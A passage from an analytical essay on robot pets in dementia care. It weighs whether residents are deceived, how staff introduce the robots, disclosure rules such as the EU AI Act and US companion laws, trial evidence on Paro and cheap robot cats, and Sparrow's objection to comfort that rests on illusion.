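### A first impression left uncorrected

Wang and colleagues think that existing definitions of robot deception miss the difference between these cases, and they propose their own. They start from dual-process theory, a family of psychological theories that distinguish two kinds of thinking. Type 1 is fast and automatic and works from surface cues. Type 2 is slow and deliberate, and can check what Type 1 has produced. Applied to a robot cat, the account goes like this:

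1. The cat purrs and turns its head, and Type 1 thinking delivers the impression of a live animal. This happens to nearly everyone.
2. In most adults, Type 2 thinking then corrects the impression. The person may go on stroking and talking to the cat anyway, having willingly set her disbelief aside.
3. In a person with dementia, the balance between the two kinds of thinking can shift with the day and the situation, and the correction may not come.
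4. She is deceived when the uncorrected impression becomes a false belief, for example that the cat is alive, that it likes her or that it is hers to feed.

The account explains why movement matters so much, since a moving robot keeps creating new first impressions to correct. It also distinguishes the joker from the woman with the crying baby robot, even though both spoke to a machine as if it could suffer. And it treats deception as something that happens in a particular encounter, which fits the evidence of wavering better than a fixed verdict on Paro would. Wang and colleagues think the therapeutic benefits could justify using the robot despite the deception if they greatly exceeded the risks, but leave open who should decide.

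### Whether an observer could tell

The definition depends on whether a person makes a particular inference, which others can't see. Suppose a woman strokes a robot cat and asks it whether it is hungry. She may believe that it gets hungry, she may be playing, or she may never have considered the matter, and a nurse across the room couldn't tell which.

A nurse can't settle this by asking her, "Do you think it's real?" The question prompts the slow reflection that was supposedly missing, so her answer only shows what she thinks once somebody has raised the subject. She may also not understand the question, or may answer to please the nurse.

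Two scenes from the Swedish fieldwork show how hard it can be to tell what a resident takes a robot to be. Care workers offered a resident named Paul a robot cat to look at, and he said it could "scare the crap out of anyone". They laughed, he didn't, and they took the cat away. Paul then said a dog would be better. Persson and colleagues present him as an example of someone who thought the cat was real, but concede that his words don't reveal whether he did. Another resident, Stig, laughed at a barking robot dog and told it that it was a funny one. Persson and colleagues place him among the residents who judged the robot to be lifeless, but note that his behaviour doesn't show what he thought. Nora, who was sitting across the table, later told the researcher that Stig thought the dog was real.

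Behaviour that takes effort should be better evidence of what a person believes about the robot, especially when nobody else is watching. *Robot Dilemmas*, by Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues, describes a woman who kept a bowl of water and cat food in her room for a robot cat that was permanently off. But the bowl may have been somebody else's idea, because staff and relatives in these homes sometimes brought bowls, food and leashes for the robots.

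Shock at discovering the truth is more convincing evidence that someone believed the robot was real. A resident called Dora was exploring a robot cat when she noticed that its ears felt like plastic, and she suggested taking it to a vet. After looking more closely, she realised that it was a robot and asked the care worker, "But why are you tricking me?" She must have believed the cat was real a minute earlier, or she would have had no reason to be upset. But evidence of this kind is only available after the person has been harmed, so it would be wrong to seek it deliberately.

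An observer can rule deception out more easily than confirm it. Someone who mentions the robot's batteries unprompted has reflected on what it is, at least for the moment. The absence of such a remark proves very little, particularly in a person who says little. So Wang and colleagues' definition is more useful for explaining what deception would be than for measuring how often it happens. They acknowledge that most of their evidence is second-hand. Researchers and carers described what residents did and said, and usually also interpreted it. Only 14 of the studies reported the severity of participants' dementia. Those studies identify 93 people with mild dementia, 49 with moderate and only 22 with severe, even though Wang and colleagues cite signs that people in the later stages are easier to deceive.

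### What staff say about the robot

The person who brings a robot seal into the room usually says something about it, and this may affect what the resident believes as much as the seal's fur does. Yet only seven of the 26 studies describe how anyone introduced the robot. In four, staff or researchers said clearly that it was a robot. In one, they handled Hiro as if it were a human baby. Wang and colleagues class the other two as neutral, although in one of them staff introduced a mobile robot called Sanne seven times as a floor cleaner, six times as a cat and five times just as "it".

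Thirteen studies describe how staff talked about the robot during the sessions. Wang and colleagues count five in which staff kept up the illusion that the robot was alive and eight in which staff explained that it was a machine, with three studies in both groups. In one of those three, a staff member told a man named Max, "This is a social robot, PARO; it has sensors in his whiskers." Staff in the same study also told Max that the robot seal was looking right at him and probably liked him.

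The count of five illusion studies is probably too low. Wang and colleagues put three further studies in a separate group because staff used the robot to motivate people. In these studies, staff said, for example, that the cat was waiting for someone to get out of bed, or that a baby needed looking after while the experimenter was busy. Both statements serve a practical purpose, but they also present the robot as alive. Adding these three studies would bring illusion to eight, the same number as explanation.

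Care workers' accounts suggest that consistent explanation is even rarer in daily practice. Redmalm and colleagues drew on 93 interviews with staff at 13 Swedish nursing homes, about two-thirds of which touched on robots, and on visits to eight homes. Only a few workers said they always told residents what the robot was. Many more preferred to stay vague and follow the resident's lead, and some tried to make the robot seem alive. Staff at one home had learned to toss a robot cat gently into a resident's lap so it seemed to have jumped up by itself. Others asked residents whether they had fed it.

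Care workers can be vague about what a robot is while saying only true things. Persson and colleagues describe a resident who wanted to be sure that a robot cat would not pee indoors. A care worker told her that the cat didn't, and later that he didn't eat any food either. Both answers were true, but neither would have told her that this was because the cat was a robot.

None of the 26 studies reports a debriefing, in which researchers tell participants afterwards about anything they concealed or let them misunderstand. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether the researchers skipped this step or just didn't report it. Debriefing is a normal safeguard in studies that involve deception, but it is hard to see how it would work here. A participant who took the seal for a live animal would be told otherwise only when it was taken away at the end of the study, and might not remember it by then.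 Ordinary care has no final session, so there is no obvious time to debrief.

### The case for saying that it is a robot

The first argument for telling people plainly is that a resident can't properly decide whether she wants a robot on her lap unless she knows that it is one. Some people refuse because it is a robot. Eva, a resident in the Swedish fieldwork, wanted nothing to do with the robot cat because it was "too childish". Care workers told Persson and colleagues that other residents found the robots ridiculous and asked for a real cat. If staff had passed the robots off as real, these residents would have lost the chance to object.

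A second argument concerns trust, because many people with dementia rely on their carers to tell them where they are and what is going on. The care workers who always told residents that the robot was a robot said to Redmalm and colleagues that lying about a device the home itself had supplied would be wrong. They thought a resident's vulnerability made honesty more important, while other care workers often drew the opposite conclusion.

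Disclosure may also reduce residents' pleasure less than people fear. Max had heard about the sensors and was still delighted with Paro. Harry, another Swedish resident, said the robot cats were "fixed" and not mobile, "but they're still great". If enough people are like Max and Harry, the illusion adds risk without adding much pleasure. The observations don't show how many are, because nobody assigned some residents to hear an explanation and others not to.

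There seem to be two versions of Dora's story, which differ on whether she was told that the cat was a robot. Redmalm and colleagues heard from a care worker that a colleague had handed a resident the cat as if it were alive, and they present the episode as a warning against lying. In Persson and colleagues' version, the care worker first told Dora that it was a robot, then played along when she suggested the vet. Both versions include the plastic ears, the vet and the accusation, so they almost certainly describe one event, which both sets of researchers heard about second-hand. If the first version is right, telling Dora the truth might have spared her the upset, but if the second is right, telling her had already failed, and she was hurt because the care worker then went back on the truth.

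### The case for leaving it open

Iversen, Persson and Redmalm (2024), from the same Swedish research group, argue that a strict transparency rule can hinder good care. They filmed 211 minutes of residents, care workers and robot pets in two homes and picked out 20 moments in which people worked out together what they were doing with the robot. They analysed each moment turn by turn, including glances and gestures. Playfulness featured in 18 of the 20.

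In one scene, a care worker brings a robot cat to Lisbet, who moved in the day before, and says only, "Have you seen, Lisbet". Lisbet asks if it is alive. The care worker doesn't answer but holds out the cat. Lisbet looks at it, touches it and answers her own question: "No." Then she pets it and speaks softly to it, as people do with animals. When it meows, the care worker looks surprised and another resident meows back.

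Iversen, Persson and Redmalm think that the care worker's silence did some good. It put Lisbet on an equal footing by letting her find out for herself, whereas an explanation would have made her the recipient of information. It also allowed residents with different views of the robot to enjoy it together. They found no case in their recordings where vagueness caused problems with misunderstanding or deception.

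The scene is persuasive, but it depends on Lisbet getting the answer right. If she had decided the cat was alive, the same silence would have left her with a false belief after she asked a direct question. The study is also unlikely to contain many cases like that, because all the residents had mild to moderate dementia, care workers suggested which situations to film, and everyone knew the researchers were interested in the robots. The films also can't show that a plain answer would have spoiled anything. A care worker could say "No, it's a robot, but feel how soft it is" and still look astonished when it meows.

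Iversen, Persson and Redmalm see a different danger, that staff may press people to play when they don't want to. A resident named Cristina joined a table where Sigrid was singing to a robot dog. Sigrid asked whether it was her dog, and Cristina called the questions stupid. The care worker steered the conversation to dogs they had owned in the past, and later joked that the robot was flirting with Cristina, who smiled. The care worker handled this skilfully, but also turned Cristina's refusal into part of the game. Iversen, Persson and Redmalm conclude that residents have a right not to play. That right seems to require some disclosure, since people can't decline to play if they don't know it's a game.

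### When the explanation is forgotten

Disclosure may have to be repeated, although both sides tend to discuss it as if it happened once. One Swedish care worker, who introduces new technology to residents and insists on telling them what it is, told Redmalm and colleagues that "you could be introducing this [robot] cat several times a day" because residents had forgotten what it was and why it was there. Most of her colleagues would not keep repeating the explanation. One called it "cruel" to keep pulling back the fur to show the switch and the battery slot, and compared it to sitting in a cinema beside somebody who insists on explaining the special effects.

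The comparison is only partly right, because a cinema audience knows that it is watching a film, whereas a resident who thinks the cat is alive doesn't know something that everyone else in the room knows. But the care worker was surely right that repeating the explanation can hurt. Each time, the resident also learns that she has misunderstood something, and if she forgets the correction, she may feel the same embarrassment an hour later without having gained any lasting understanding.

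An explanation the person remembers for only ten minutes can still inform a choice made in that time, and under the Mental Capacity Act a decision can stand even if the person later forgets making it. It therefore makes sense to tell someone what the robot is each time a carer offers it. A truthful introduction also keeps the carer from starting a false belief, even if the person forms one later. Relatives and other staff who hear the introduction will remember it, which matters if the resident later asks one of them what the robot is.

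If a resident forgets that staff told her the pet was a robot, their explanation can't keep her correctly informed through the afternoon. Anyone who defends the robot pet because staff told her what it was is relying on a belief she may no longer have.

Wang and colleagues offer three suggestions that take some account of this. Staff should consider how the person is that day. They should introduce the robot with a brief, non-technical mention of how it works, such as the sensors in its whiskers. And if the person comes to see it as alive, staff may go along with the person but shouldn't feed the belief. The last suggestion is hard to follow in practice. If a resident says that her robot cat looks hungry, a carer who says "Does he?" is going along with her, but one who asks the next morning whether he has eaten is starting to feed the belief.

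### What the rules require

Dosso, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Designing user-centered policy for social robotics*, analysed 47 policy documents on social robots published between 2010 and April 2021 and found that only about a third mentioned deception. They then interviewed 17 people with personal or professional experience of ageing and dementia, who pointed out that the policies contained too little about dementia in particular.

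The British *Principles of Robotics* clearly apply to robot pets that cannot speak. The commentary on the fourth principle discusses robot toys that comfort people who can't keep an animal, and the drafters worried that a manufacturer might invent needs for the toy that cost its owner money. The commentary permits a robot to give an impression of real intelligence as long as anyone who owns or uses it can "lift the curtain" and find out what it really is. The drafters suggested a visible bar code or a public register for this. This is a much weaker requirement than making sure the user knows. Paro would easily meet it if a daughter could look it up, even if her mother took it for a seal. The drafters did not intend the principles as hard-and-fast law, although BS 8611, a British Standard on robot ethics, incorporates them.

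Swedish guidance is stricter. In 2014 the national medical ethics council advised that nobody should lead patients to believe a robot has abilities it lacks. The advice covers both talking robots and robot pets that don't speak, and the interviews show that care workers often depart from it. According to Redmalm and colleagues, Britain's Mental Health Foundation accepts that a carer may sometimes go along with a belief that a person with dementia has formed on her own, but is wary of robot animals because using them imposes a false reality instead of following hers.

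The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and since 2 August 2026 its Article 50 has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, explain that this duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. A care worker does not breach it by talking about a robot seal as if it were alive. The information must be clear and accessible and must come no later than the first interaction, but this does little for a person with dementia who forgets it before the next one.

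The law firm Stephenson Harwood's summary of the guidelines lists humanoid robots and companion devices among the systems covered. A talking companion such as ElliQ would therefore fall under Article 50 if sold in the EU. Robot pets are less certain, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and it is not meant to cover machines that only follow rules people wrote in advance. A Joy for All cat that purrs when a hand trips a sensor almost certainly doesn't meet that definition. Paro learns from being stroked, so a lawyer could argue that it does or that it doesn't.

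The second reason is that the duty does not apply when it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI. The test is whether this would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", in the circumstances in which the system is used. Most such people would see that Paro is a machine. Under the Act's preamble, however, providers should consider the characteristics of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them. A company that markets a robot for dementia care would therefore struggle to argue that its users can tell it is a machine just because visitors can.

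Article 5 of the same Act prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The prohibition does not depend on speech, so a silent robot could breach it if the robot counts as an AI system. It applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A doll that pleaded with its owner to spend her savings on it might meet that test, but a robot seal that persuaded a woman to stroke it for an hour clearly would not.

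California and New York both have laws on AI companions, written mainly for chatbots. California's took effect in January 2026 and applies to systems with a natural-language interface, which excludes a robot that only purrs. As enacted, it requires a notice to adults only where a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. Few people would think that of a talking lamp like ElliQ or a doll like Hyodol, so the law may not require a notice for them either.

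New York's law has been in force since November 2025 and goes further. It covers systems that simulate a humanlike relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. The operator must tell users at the start, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human, and must repeat this at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California requires three-hourly reminders only for users whom the operator knows to be minors, so New York's is the only one of these rules with a timetable for reminding adults. Someone who forgets within minutes will still have forgotten the notice long before it is repeated. ElliQ's owners also seldom mistake it for a human, and the notice doesn't correct a man who knows that it isn't human but thinks that it worries about him. Robot pets hold no conversations,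 so the law probably covers ElliQ but none of the robot cats and dogs that New York has given out.

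## What trials of robot pets measure and find

Many defenders of robot pets accept that some residents misunderstand what the robots are, but argue that the benefits outweigh this. Their argument depends on how much good the robots do. Trials report scores for mood, agitation, engagement or loneliness, called measured wellbeing here. A good score does not mean that a person's life is going well overall, and none of the scales described below measures whether the person thought the robot was alive.

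### Who does the rating

Care staff fill in most of the scales. The usual scale for agitation is the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) used its short version in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, the largest trial of Paro. Staff rate how often a resident showed each of 14 agitated behaviours over the previous two weeks, which gives a total between 14 and 70. On the broader Neuropsychiatric Inventory, staff score twelve kinds of symptom, including delusions, anxiety, depression and apathy, and record how much the symptoms disrupt their own work.

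Unlike visiting researchers, staff see residents every day. But they rate residents' behaviour from memory, often in a hurry, and they know whether their home has a robot. Agitation scales also mostly record behaviour that troubles other people, so a woman who sits silent and miserable in her chair all afternoon gets a good score.

Filming residents avoids relying on anyone's memory of how they behaved. In the Paro trial, research assistants filmed each resident for 30 minutes on five occasions. Trained coders measured how long the person showed pleasure, anger, sadness, anxiety or a neutral expression, how long they were agitated, and how long they looked at, talked to or handled the seal. When the researchers checked, the coders agreed almost perfectly. But the film covers only two and a half hours per person over 15 weeks, and a coder who sees a man smile at Paro can't tell whether he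 is amused by a machine or thinks a seal likes him.

Researchers can't observe loneliness in this way, so they ask people about it, often with a standard questionnaire called the UCLA Loneliness Scale. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a meta-analysis, lists a New Zealand trial that used the scale with 34 older people, about half of them cognitively impaired. Half the participants spent two hours a week with Paro for 12 weeks while the others did crafts, watched films or played bingo. Loneliness fell slightly in the Paro group, but quality of life showed no clear change. People with severe dementia often can't answer such questions. When Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues (2022) tried a three-question version of the scale in *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, they got too few answers to analyse.

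### The largest trial of Paro

Moyle and colleagues enrolled 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities in south-east Queensland, Australia. They assigned whole facilities at random, so that residents wouldn't see their neighbours getting something different. In nine facilities, 138 people received Paro. In ten others, 140 people received the same seal with its robotics switched off, which the researchers call a plush toy. In the remaining nine, 137 people continued their usual care.

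A research assistant gave each resident in the Paro group the robot seal three afternoons a week for ten weeks, repeating a fixed introduction and then leaving the resident alone with it for 15 minutes. Someone had led the sessions in earlier Paro trials, so nobody could tell how much of the effect came from the robot and how much from human company. Residents in the Paro group received an average of about 26 of the 30 planned sessions.

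The table gives the main results after ten weeks. The video scores compare the 15 minutes before a session with the 15 minutes during it. Positive numbers favour the first group named. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true differences that would fit the data. If the interval includes zero, the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Paro against plush seal | Paro against usual care | Plush seal against usual care |
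|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 13.06 (9.06 to 17.05) | Not compared | Not compared |
| Talking to or about it | 3.61 (0.81 to 6.40) | Not compared | Not compared |
| Handling it | 6.34 (−0.77 to 13.45) | Not compared | Not compared |
| Pleasure | 0.79 (−0.15 to 1.74) | 1.12 (0.29 to 1.94) | 0.32 (−0.45 to 1.10) |
| Less neutral expression | −0.50 (−2.86 to 1.86) | 3.09 (0.45 to 5.72) | 3.58 (1.26 to 5.91) |
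| Less agitation on video | 1.28 (−1.66 to 4.21) | 3.33 (0.86 to 5.79) | 2.05 (−0.48 to 4.57) |
| Less agitation in staff ratings | 0.99 (−3.78 to 5.76) | 1.89 (−2.02 to 5.81) | 0.90 (−4.11 to 5.92) |

Paro did clearly better than the plush seal only on engagement, with residents looking at it much more and talking somewhat more. Compared with usual care, Paro brought slightly more pleasure and slightly less visible agitation. The effect was 0.20 for pleasure and 0.12 for agitation, measured as a fraction of the spread in people's scores. Moyle and colleagues count 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large. Staff ratings of agitation showed no difference between any of the groups.

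The staff ratings and the videos may not conflict. Residents had three short sessions a week, 45 minutes in total, while staff rated the whole of the past fortnight. Paro could calm a resident while it is on her lap without affecting how she feels that evening. The staff ratings are also the trial's weakest data. Many care workers left the form blank or half finished, especially in week 10, and the researchers filled the gaps with each resident's previous score, which tends to hide change. They report average changes on this scale for only 209 of the 415 residents.

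The coding of the videos could also be biased. Moyle and colleagues had each coder work on only one group to keep them unaware of the others, but a coder who watches a seal blink still knows that it is a robot. If the Paro coders were slightly quicker to see pleasure than the others, this bias would look like an effect of Paro. The high agreement between coders makes a large error of this kind unlikely, but the differences in pleasure and agitation are small enough for a small error to matter.

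### Novelty and anger

In the first week, Paro brought 5.51 points more pleasure than the plush seal (2.95 to 8.06), a medium-sized effect. By week 5 the gap was down to 1.62 points and could have been due to chance. It shrank partly because people's gain in pleasure during a Paro session fell, from 6.15 points in week 1 to 4.59 in week 5 and 2.71 in week 10. They also spent less time looking at Paro as the weeks went on, though still much longer than at the plush seal. Five weeks after the sessions ended, Moyle and colleagues found almost no lasting effects.

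The trial didn't record what residents believed about the seal, so it can't show whether the decline came from an illusion wearing off. People also tire of films and card games without being deceived about what they are. Someone with poor memory might be expected to find the seal new each time, so the decline suggests that some familiarity builds up even in people who can't recall the last session.

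Paro also made some people angrier. Anger during sessions rose by about one point compared with usual care in weeks 1 and 5, roughly as much as pleasure rose over the whole trial. The researchers reviewed the films and found that the anger came from a small group and wasn't aimed at the seal. Some objected to the interruption, some to other residents handling Paro, and some to the research assistant taking it away. Moyle and colleagues nevertheless list anger as a possible adverse effect. A less neutral expression therefore isn't necessarily a benefit, since it may be an angry one.

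### How much the movement adds

Wang and colleagues' review suggests that movement can mislead even residents who otherwise know that their pet is a robot, which is why the switched-off seal matters for the ethics. If it comforted people as well as a moving seal, the comfort could not justify the extra deception, because carers could provide that comfort without it.

The trial gives this argument some support. The plush seal reduced neutral expressions at least as much as Paro did. In the video observations, agitation was 2.05 points lower with the plush seal than with usual care, and another 1.28 points lower with Paro. On these best estimates, about 60% of Paro's calming effect came without any lifelike behaviour. The share was under 30% for pleasure.

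But these shares are very uncertain. The confidence interval for the difference in agitation between Paro and the plush seal runs from −1.66 to 4.21, so the movement might account for all of the benefit or none of it. The plush seal was also not clearly better than usual care for pleasure or agitation. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be used effectively where money is short, which goes a little further than these results support. A fairer reading is that they show neither that movement is needed to calm people nor that a still toy is enough.

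The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of deception. Some people respond to still objects as if they were alive or had once been, like the resident who called a toy dog dead. A resident might take a switched-off Paro for a sleeping or dead seal, which could make it less pleasant than a toy designed to be still. To learn whether the comfort depends on a false belief, researchers would need to record what each resident thought the seal was and check whether those who knew it was a machine benefited less.

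A robot that gets residents to look and talk may be worth having, since residents in all three groups spent most of their filmed time without a seal sitting, wandering, lying down or asleep. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics*, a review, describes an earlier study in which 30 residents talked more to Paro than to a stuffed lion and showed more positive expressions. The clearest gain from lifelike behaviour is therefore attention. But anything that moves can easily attract attention, and the trial's coders counted only engagement with the seal. Whether a resident is better off for looking at the seal depends on what she gets from it. The trial measured this as pleasure, and Paro's lead over the plush seal on that measure had mostly gone by week 5.

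### Steps, sleep and severe agitation

The same trial produced several further papers. For *Effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues had residents wear armbands for 24 hours at four points in the study. After ten weeks, daytime steps had fallen by about 269 more in the Paro group than in the usual-care group (37 to 501), and night-time steps by about 65 more than in the plush-seal group (7 to 123). Sleep did not improve. Average sleep at night fell by half an hour in the Paro group, but this change did not differ reliably from those in the other groups.

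Neither result is much evidence about wellbeing. The researchers treat less walking as a sign of less agitation, because agitation includes restlessness and wandering. But they admit that movement is usually healthy and that they did not record what anyone was doing. A resident who took fewer steps may have been calmer, or may just have sat longer holding the robot seal. Many people disliked the armbands or lost them, so the daytime analysis covers only 175 of the 415 residents.

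One hope for robot pets is that care homes can use them in place of sedating drugs. A drop in medication use would have been more convincing evidence, but Moyle and colleagues report no significant change in any group.

In *Does Cognitive Impairment and Agitation in Dementia Influence Intervention Effectiveness?*, Jones, Moyle and colleagues (2018) looked at who responded to Paro, using data only from the 138 people in the Paro group. Those with severe agitation at the start were still the most agitated at week 10, and the researchers recommend using Paro only for people with low to moderate agitation. That would be a problem for care homes, which most often want a robot for the residents who are hardest to calm.

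The evidence for the recommendation is thin, though. Agitated people tend to stay agitated whatever anyone gives them, and with no comparison group, the analysis can't rule out that Paro helped them. Jones and colleagues also found that people with milder cognitive impairment showed more pleasure and looked at Paro more, but these links were very weak.

### What the benefit costs

Koh, Ang and Casey (2021), in *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia*, put the price of a Paro at about $6,000, roughly as much as 50 Joy for All cats or dogs.

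Mervin and colleagues worked out the cost-effectiveness of Paro from the Australian trial. Koh and colleagues cite their paper as finding that the plush toy was marginally better value for money than the robot. A Japanese trial by Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, cites it as showing that Paro is good value compared with group activities and sensory therapies. These findings can both be true because they compare Paro with different alternatives. Paro may be a reasonable purchase for a home that would otherwise pay for a structured programme, but a poor one if a soft toy would do.

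Price also affects how people use the robots. Residents of a home with one expensive seal have to share it, which means fixed sessions, cleaning and somebody taking it away, whereas a person can keep a cheap cat all day. But cheap pets break, and Bradwell and colleagues counted five damaged or faulty ones out of 18 over eight months in eight care homes. Three dogs malfunctioned, one cat had broken limbs, and another was ruined when somebody dropped it in urine.

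### Cheap cats and dogs

Bradwell and colleagues ran a trial in eight care homes in Cornwall, England, in 2020. They gave four homes, chosen at random, a Joy for All cat and dog for staff to use as they saw fit, while the other four carried on as before. Some residents had a pet for 15 minutes, and others kept one day and night. This is much closer to ordinary use than three supervised handovers a week.

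After four months, the average score on the Neuropsychiatric Inventory had fallen from 19.19 to 9.62 in the homes with robots and risen by 2.76 points in the control homes. Staff also reported less disruption to their work. Anxiety, depression, apathy and delusions improved compared with the control homes. There was no clear improvement in agitation, communication or challenging behaviour, measured on a separate scale.

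This effect is far bigger than any in the Australian trial, and longer contact with the pets might explain part of the difference. But its size is open to doubt. The staff who rated the residents knew which homes had robots, and Bradwell and colleagues acknowledge that this alone might have produced the improvement. The statistical test also treated residents as independent, although the researchers had randomised only eight whole homes. Residents in one home share the same routines and the same two raters, so two optimistic raters could shift a whole home's scores. Ignoring this makes the result look more certain than it is.

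The second round of ratings took place in May 2020, during the first Covid lockdown. Twenty of the 83 residents had died by then, 15 of them in the homes with robots. The researchers asked about the deaths and found no sign of a connection with the pets. Still, the analysis covers only the 63 survivors, 26 of whom were in homes with robots.

On these scales, the score for delusions can improve even while a robot gives people a new false belief. Staff in the homes with robots recorded fewer delusions, yet in later interviews they mentioned 14 times that residents thought the pets were real. They may not have counted this belief as a delusion, perhaps because it upset nobody.

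Bradwell and colleagues also conclude that the pets had no novelty effect over eight months. That conclusion depends on interviews with staff, because the researchers did not repeat the scales after four months and the staff diaries stopped then too. Interviews can show that homes were still using the pets, but they can't rule out the gradual fall in pleasure that the Australian films showed.

Other evidence on the cheap pets is weaker still. Koh and colleagues found nine studies, most of poor to fair quality. Five reported less agitation, but only one of these used an agitation scale, and it had 11 residents and no control group. In the largest study, 216 older people without cognitive impairment who lived at home received pets. Their loneliness scores fell after a month and were still lower after two. However, many people dropped out and there was no control group, so the fall might partly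 reflect the attention participants received, or the tendency of people who join a study when they are especially lonely to feel better later.

Bradwell and colleagues describe a hospital trial in which 80 older patients kept a Joy for All pet throughout their stay and a comparison group of 80 had 15-minute visits from a nursing student. The patients with pets had less delirium and loneliness and fewer falls, but no less depression. It is unclear how many of the patients had dementia.

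### The newest results

Inoue and colleagues published their Japanese trial in February 2026 but collected the data before the pandemic. Staff in six group homes put Paro on a table in the day room and invited residents to play with it for an hour, either once or three times a week. After a month, symptom severity had improved by 1.98 points more in the group offered three sessions a week than in the group offered one, but the confidence interval (−0.15 to 4.10) includes zero. The burden of care reported by staff did fall more in the three-session group, by 3.29 points (0.32 to 6.26).

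Inoue and colleagues attribute the uncertain result on symptoms to the sample size. They had planned for 147 participants but analysed 85 because Covid cut the study short. They may be right, but even a larger trial of this design could not show that Paro works, because every participant had Paro. The researchers left out a control group because they considered its effectiveness already well supported. The thrice-weekly group also started with milder symptoms, and the care workers who supplied the ratings knew how often participants had Paro. Takanori Shibata, Paro's inventor, co-wrote the paper but took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

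*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) is a meta-analysis, which combines trials to get a more precise estimate than any one trial can give. It covers 34 randomised trials of social robots with 2,476 participants, some of them children. The two results most relevant to robot pets come from trials with older people, nearly all with dementia.

- For neuropsychiatric symptoms, six trials with 650 people gave an average effect of 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84), which is small to moderate.
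- For agitation, four Paro trials with 484 people gave 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71), which could be chance.

Kim and Jeon also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range of effects a new care home might see. For neuropsychiatric symptoms, the interval ran from −0.42 to 1.30. A manager who buys robots because of the average effect in past trials could therefore see a large improvement, no change, or a moderate worsening.

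When Kim and Jeon recalculated the average effect leaving out one trial at a time, it stopped being statistically significant in five cases out of six. The Cornish trial, which had problems with its ratings, contributed the largest effect. In another trial, the published table seems to show anxiety and depression rising with Paro, but the conclusion describes a fall in anxiety, and the reviewers had to guess which was meant. In one passage, the review mistakenly attributes the Australian result on staff-rated agitation to a Hong Kong trial. It rates the certainty of the evidence as low for neuropsychiatric symptoms and very low for everything else, and concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support routine use.

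*From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, a review of reviews from December 2025, is less cautious. It includes an earlier meta-analysis by Ong and colleagues of 14 studies of Paro, humanoid robots and lifelike baby dolls. They found significant improvements in agitation (an effect of 0.38) and positive mood (0.43), but no significant improvement in depression, anxiety or quality of life. Kim and Jeon's estimate for agitation is similar but less certain, because they used a stricter statistical method that gives wider intervals when there are few trials.

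A properly blinded trial is unlikely, because people can see whether they are holding a robot. Kim and Jeon judged that none of the 34 trials had a low overall risk of bias, mainly because they weren't properly blinded. It helps to give the control group a toy that doesn't move and to have outsiders do the rating. The best-controlled comparison so far, Paro against the plush seal, also found some of the smallest effects on mood and agitation.

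Some individual trials are more encouraging. In Norway, residents who took part in group sessions with Paro, a robot seal, for 12 weeks were less agitated and less depressed at follow-up. Quality of life improved only among residents with severe dementia. But someone led the sessions, so the benefit may have come from the robot, the leader or the company of other residents.

### Residents who did not want the robot

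An average can hide people who gained nothing or were upset. In Cornwall, one care worker in each home gave overall verdicts on residents from memory. Of the 61 surviving residents they assessed, 15 had never interacted with a pet. Of the 54 residents who had interacted with one, including some who later died, the care workers thought that 46 had benefited and that one man was worse off.

The residents who ignored the pets mostly had mild dementia, while those who used them had moderate to severe dementia on average. Staff may have steered the pets towards more impaired residents during the pandemic, and sociable people often preferred games and company. Still, this pattern is uncomfortable for defenders of robot pets, because the people who use a pet most may also be the least able to remember that it is a robot.

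Koh and colleagues collected the negative reactions reported in the nine studies they reviewed. Some people found the pets creepy, and a few tried to harm them. Other reactions apparently happened because people thought the pet was alive, or at least responded as if it were. One person worried about a robot cat's wellbeing whenever it meowed, until relatives switched it off. Others were distressed when the cat rolled over, because they thought it was falling. Several residents turned a pet down because they didn't want the responsibility of a cat, and one man asked for a cage and a collar for the pet and grew frustrated at having to look after it.

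The lifelike behaviour itself distressed some residents, and a still toy would at least not have meowed or rolled over. A group's average can still improve when one resident becomes more anxious and three become calmer. Weighing the deception against the benefit therefore requires results for individual residents, which the trials rarely report in enough detail.

Some trials also screen out people who dislike the robot. Inoue and colleagues excluded anyone who seemed averse to Paro, a robotic seal, and reported no harms. The exclusion was considerate, but it means the results apply only to people who already tolerated Paro.

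Tolerance can also change. *Using a therapeutic companion robot for dementia symptoms in long-term care*, which reflects on the Australian trial, describes the same person responding differently at different times and calls for continual reassessment. It also treats giving Paro to residents and taking it back as a separate ethical problem. The research assistants asked for each resident's verbal agreement before every session, which a care home could also do. But they had to take Paro away after 15 minutes, even from people who wanted to keep it.

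## Whether comfort that rests on an illusion is a benefit

In the trials, robot pets pleased or calmed some residents, mostly while the robot was on their laps. Robert Sparrow would not count most of this as a benefit, however large the effect, because he thinks it depends on a mistake. He published his argument in 2002, and later writers have challenged nearly every step of it.

### Sparrow's argument

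Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, wrote mainly about Aibo, Sony's robot dog, which had sold about 90,000 by then. Sony's promotional material called Aibo "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and some researchers were proposing robot pets as company for lonely older people. Sparrow's argument against this has five steps:

1. A robot pet has no experiences, so it cannot share them with its owner or return affection.
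2. The main benefits of owning one therefore depend on mistaking it, consciously or not, for a real animal.
3. So anyone who benefits much from a robot pet must systematically delude themselves about the relationship. Sparrow calls this "sentimentality of a morally deplorable sort".
4. People have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and such sentimentality breaches it.
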